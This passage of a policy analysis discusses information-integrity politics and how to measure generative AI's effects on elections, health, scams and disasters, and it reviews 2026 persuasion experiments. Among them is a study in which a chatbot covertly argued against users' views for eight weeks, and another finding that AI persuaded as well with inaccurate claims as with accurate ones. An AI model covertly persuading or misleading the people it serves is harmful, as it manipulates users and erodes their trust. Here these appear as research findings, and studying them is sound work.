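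The fear of state control is strongest on the American right. In *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*, the conservative advocacy group C-Fam considers the UN's principles a blueprint for censorship. The charge is sweeping, but Yadav and colleagues also expected misuse in countries with authoritarian pasts or tendencies. They wanted the term tied to human rights treaties, with red lines for governments, and they warned against focusing too narrowly on truth. Poynter (2024), the journalism institute, suggested that information integrity, as a positive goal, could help fact-checkers answer accusations of censorship because it also includes independent journalism and open public archives.

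The 2023 framework makes this defence harder. To improve accuracy, Adam and colleagues suggested links between government agencies, civil society and technology companies for "efficient monitoring and takedowns of disinformation", and lists of trusted sources for companies and donors. American critics had attacked such arrangements as censorship by proxy. The framework has safeguards, including a review of emergency content rules after a crisis and possibly an independent body to balance the power of governments and companies. But the authors have only partly answered the objection, because they called for red lines in 2026 without specifying any.

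The American field that might have taken up their proposals has shrunk. Jackson (2025) wrote in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* that it had been in disarray since January 2025. The closure of the US Agency for International Development and the State Department's retreat from democracy programmes had left a funding gap too large to fill, and technology companies had stalled or reversed their own efforts. Adam Fivenson, formerly of the National Endowment for Democracy, told Jackson that there was "no longer a professional community" deeply engaged in the issue in the United States. Some former members had moved into consulting, and others had found support in Europe.

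Fivenson also said that the field kept changing its terminology, partly to suit politics. In the same conversation, Fivenson defined information integrity by whether citizens are more likely to find high-quality information than low-quality information, while Samantha Bradshaw of American University preferred to see it as a process and a system. The Trump administration cut information integrity programmes too, despite the newer name.

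The pressure has since reached Europe. Jahangir and Fleck (2026) reported in *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics* that Canada, Lithuania and the EU's diplomatic service had their logos covered at a conference in Vilnius in October. The Guardian reported that Washington had urged several countries to drop their sponsorship. The EU service and Canada attributed their decisions to the programme and its framing, and both still took part. Canada withdrew its sponsorship even though it had supported the Ukraine network and, with the Netherlands, launched a 2023 declaration on information integrity that 34 governments signed.

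In the same month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that American states and companies were getting less federal help against foreign influence before the midterm elections. Yadav and colleagues' procedure depends on governments agreeing on a definition. When they did their research, the United States co-chaired the OECD's hub for such work with France, but is now an unlikely partner.

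## Measuring what generative AI changes

Before 2025, Lai mostly discussed AI as an example of broader problems. The 2022 elections commentary treated deepfakes and bots as adding to a problem that started with voters' data, and none of its remedies was specific to AI. The Lawfare article that Yadav and Lai published in March 2024 opened with two cases of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. In one, the party of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister of Pakistan, got round his imprisonment by openly using a synthetic version of his voice to give a speech. In the other, someone set out to deceive Democrats in New Hampshire with a telephone call in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in a primary. Neither case shows how many people changed their behaviour.

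Only one of Lai's papers is wholly about AI, and it covers how to measure what the technology changes. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argued that governments must measure generative AI's effects to make good policy on it, because otherwise they may miss the worst problems or make things worse.

### Many fears, few measurements

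The authors reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm generative AI might do to the information environment. The fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making appeared in just over a third of them. Concern about larger influence operations appeared in slightly more than a fifth, and concerns about persuasion and falling trust in institutions appeared in similar proportions.

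Only nine of the 86 studies claimed to measure impact. Some tested whether people could tell AI content from human work, or asked how confident they were in doing so. Others tested whether seeing AI content affected people's memory. All nine were one-off laboratory studies of narrow topics. Lai and colleagues objected that such experiments treat a single piece of content as the main cause of a belief, whereas people normally see many messages, often repeatedly, and already have opinions. They also wanted observations from real settings.

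They then brought together sixteen people, some who investigated abuses of generative AI and others with experience measuring change. The participants listed their fears, grouped them and ranked them. They settled on seven areas: healthcare, the legal system, scams, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, information during natural disasters, elections, and intimate images made without consent. Many of these involve crime, which the authors thought might reflect the participants' work. The list is therefore a set of test cases, and economists or teachers would probably have produced a different one.

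For each area, the participants looked for an event that would show the feared outcome had happened, and asked what else could have caused it. Working in pairs, they then designed ways to measure the change. The same four questions kept coming up:

- Can researchers reliably detect that AI produced the content?
- What is the baseline, the earlier state against which they will judge the change?
- Is the system they are studying controlled, like a court, or sprawling, like a whole society?
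- What else influences the outcome, and how can they account for it?

### Detection and baselines

Six of the seven areas required detecting AI-generated content. People can look for visual flaws, such as badly aligned eyes in a generated face, but these flaws become rarer as the technology improves. Software classifiers vary in reliability. A third approach records where content came from, either by adding a watermark to AI output or by certifying that a camera took a photograph. But people can fake or remove watermarks, and makers of open-source models do not have to add them. Lai and colleagues also warned that treating such certificates as a sign of credibility could favour the largest AI companies.

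An example invented for this report illustrates the difficulty. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 false messages about voting, 100 of which were made by AI. Their detector catches 80 percent of the AI-made messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900. Of the 125 messages it flags, 45, or more than a third, were not made by AI. It also misses 20 AI-made messages.

If the researchers know both error rates, they can still correct the total. They subtract 5 percent of all the messages (50) from the 125 flagged, then divide the remaining 75 by 0.75, which is the share of AI-made messages the detector catches (80 percent) minus the share of human-written ones it wrongly flags (5 percent). The result is 100. This correction fails if the technology changes and the error rates change with it. Suppose AI makes 200 of the next year's 1,000 messages, but text from newer models is harder to spot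 and the detector now catches only half of it. The detector flags 140 messages and the old correction gives 120, so the researchers report a 20 percent rise when the number of AI-made messages has doubled.

Authorities tracked losses from online scams before generative AI arrived, which provides a baseline for measuring change. A victim who heard a relative's voice on the telephone can also usually find out afterwards whether the call was genuine. Most earlier research on influence operations, however, consists of separate case studies that nobody has combined into a systematic record, so there is little evidence to support a claim that AI has increased their scale, even if it is true.

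Researchers need two baselines to test some fears about generative AI, such as the fear that fabricated papers are eroding trust in science. The first is the number of unreliable papers that journals rejected or retracted before generative AI. Databases cover retractions, but only editors and reviewers know about rejections. The second is a survey of trust in science, repeated over several years, because an increase in bad papers doesn't prove that the public noticed.

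### A hospital and an election

Lai and colleagues expected the most credible results to come from controlled systems where people routinely record their use of AI. The answers to their four questions are very different for a hospital than for an election.

| Question | Hospital using AI for notes or diagnosis | National election |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff can record each use | Senders can hide their use of AI |
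| Baseline | Patient records from earlier years | Scattered case studies and many separate measures of democratic health |
| Type of system | One provider holds most of the relevant data | Platforms, media, parties and officials each hold a part |
| Other influences | How ill the patients are and how doctors work | Candidates, events, other media and existing loyalties |

The authors suggested comparing how often doctors follow an AI system's output with how often patients come to harm. That comparison could mislead, even in a hospital. If doctors consult the system mainly about difficult cases, its use will be associated with bad outcomes even when its advice is good. Randomly choosing which doctors or patients get the system would solve this problem. That is practical in a hospital, but not when patients diagnose themselves with a chatbot at home, where there may be no record outside the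 conversation.

Officials can count who evacuated in a disaster, but some people stay behind because they never received the order, did not understand it, could not afford to leave or had a disabled relative to care for. A researcher has to rule out these reasons before blaming a false AI-generated report.

For elections, the authors proposed studying how AI affects people's ability to find their polling place, rather than its effect on democracy as a whole. Voter suppression is illegal in the United States, so states hold official information on incidents such as false directions to the polls. Researchers could combine this with a survey that asks people whether they had planned to vote, what information they consulted and whether it took them to the right place. They would measure impact by counting the people who failed to vote because of AI-generated content but would have voted with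 reliable information. The count would include people misled by deliberate deception and people given a wrong address by a chatbot.

This is the paper's most useful idea, because it measures something people did. But voters may not remember where they got an address, let alone know whether AI wrote the message, so researchers still face the detection problem. The number also doesn't quite measure the change AI caused, because someone who sends false directions with a chatbot's help might otherwise have written them by hand and misled many of the same voters. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many people such messages misled before the technology existed.

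### Whether to wait for the evidence

Three weeks earlier, Carnegie had published a much more urgent view. In *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?*, Csernatoni (2024) wrote that generative AI lets hostile states and domestic politicians produce misleading content faster than governments can respond. The same tools can translate, distribute and amplify it, so one group could automate work that used to need many people. Csernatoni pointed to fake audio of politicians in Britain and Slovakia, and to a Turkish presidential candidate who withdrew in 2023 after explicit AI-generated videos spread.

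This position is strong because some of the damage may be slow and hard to undo. If people stop trusting anything they see, they may also stop trusting accurate reporting and election results, and by the time surveys can detect the decline, it will be too late to prevent it. Csernatoni therefore wanted governments to hold companies legally and financially accountable, set standards for watermarks and teach the public about AI. But most of the examples show only that false content circulated, not that it changed anyone's vote.

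*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that such fears greatly exaggerated AI's effect on elections, because the predicted disruption of the 2024 elections did not happen and politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more. The argument also rests on older research into persuasion. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. On this reasoning, if billions of dollars of professional advertising achieve so little, cheaper content is unlikely to achieve much more.

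They also thought alarm could draw attention away from threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, encourage poor policy, and itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

The work of Lai and colleagues poses a problem both for people who think generative AI has a grave effect on elections and for people who think the effect is negligible. A list of deepfakes can't establish a grave effect without reliable detection or a baseline. The quiet outcome of the 2024 elections is good evidence against an overwhelming effect but much weaker evidence against a small one in a close race, so it can't establish that the effect is negligible.

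Whether to act before the effects of generative AI have been measured depends on the policy. A law against lying about polling places need not wait, because the case for it never depended on new tools. Rules that require people to disclose their use of AI can also come early, because they produce some of the missing data. Lai and colleagues suggested that courts ask everyone involved in a case whether and how they used AI. Broad powers to remove AI-generated political content are harder to justify early, because they restrict speech, depend on detectors that make mistakes, and respond to an effect that nobody has yet measured.

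### Evidence from 2026

Later research has made the threat look more serious in one respect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI system or a human, and rate their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

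The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. This supports Csernatoni's call to hold companies responsible, since the audience can't be relied on to catch the errors.

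All four questions can be answered from these experiments, but only for experimental conditions. The researchers knew who had talked to AI, measured opinions beforehand, controlled the setting and assigned partners at random, which balances out other influences. Unlike the nine studies in the 2025 review, they also measured real donations and contacted people again months later. By then AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human partners' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

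*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Surveying opinions is therefore a poor substitute for counting what people do, which supports the polling-place proposal.

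The best test of ordinary use came in November. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

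This experiment answers the question about other influences better than earlier work could, because it randomly assigned people during their normal use of a chatbot. Participants' earlier views and the unmodified chatbot provide a clear baseline, and detection wasn't a problem because the researchers had built the system. The result favours Simon and Altay's view. Chatbots can't make people sit through an argument, and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. But the small effect reflects both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. The result could be different for a topic that users raise every day, or for a false answer to someone who asks where to vote.

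By September, Simon had accepted that AI can persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argued that getting people's attention is harder. He also noted that in a study of more than 42,000 people, models were more persuasive when they gave more facts, while tailoring arguments to the individual did little. This weakens one fear behind Lai's 2022 commentary, that detailed profiles let campaigns craft irresistible messages, but not the concern that profiles let them choose whom to mislead about voting.

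In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence that the laboratory results had carried over to the real world. But a covert campaign that works well may leave little for outsiders to find. Some uses can still be studied. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes midterm campaigns that experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. A campaign knows whom it texted, so it could run a controlled experiment by picking recipients at random and comparing their turnout with everyone else's.

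Counts of advertising in the midterms cover much more of the real election but provide less evidence about effects. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or altered with AI, up from 33 in May (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The group searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and had its own staff look for signs of AI. It called the result an undercount. In October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that the group's tally had reached 220.

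After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. This implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 in 2024, when AI-generated political images were already common, so some of the increase may come from people looking harder for such ads. AI-generated ads also made up less than 3 percent of all political ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

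The counts are a partial answer to the detection question because they set a minimum, and they provide a weak baseline. They don't separate the effect of AI from that of the candidates, the money or the message, so they can't be used to determine whether AI changed any votes. Even the minimum is hard to establish, because 69 percent of the advertisements in the September count carried no disclaimer about AI and no federal rule required one. If Congress adopted such a rule before the next election, researchers would at least have a better count.
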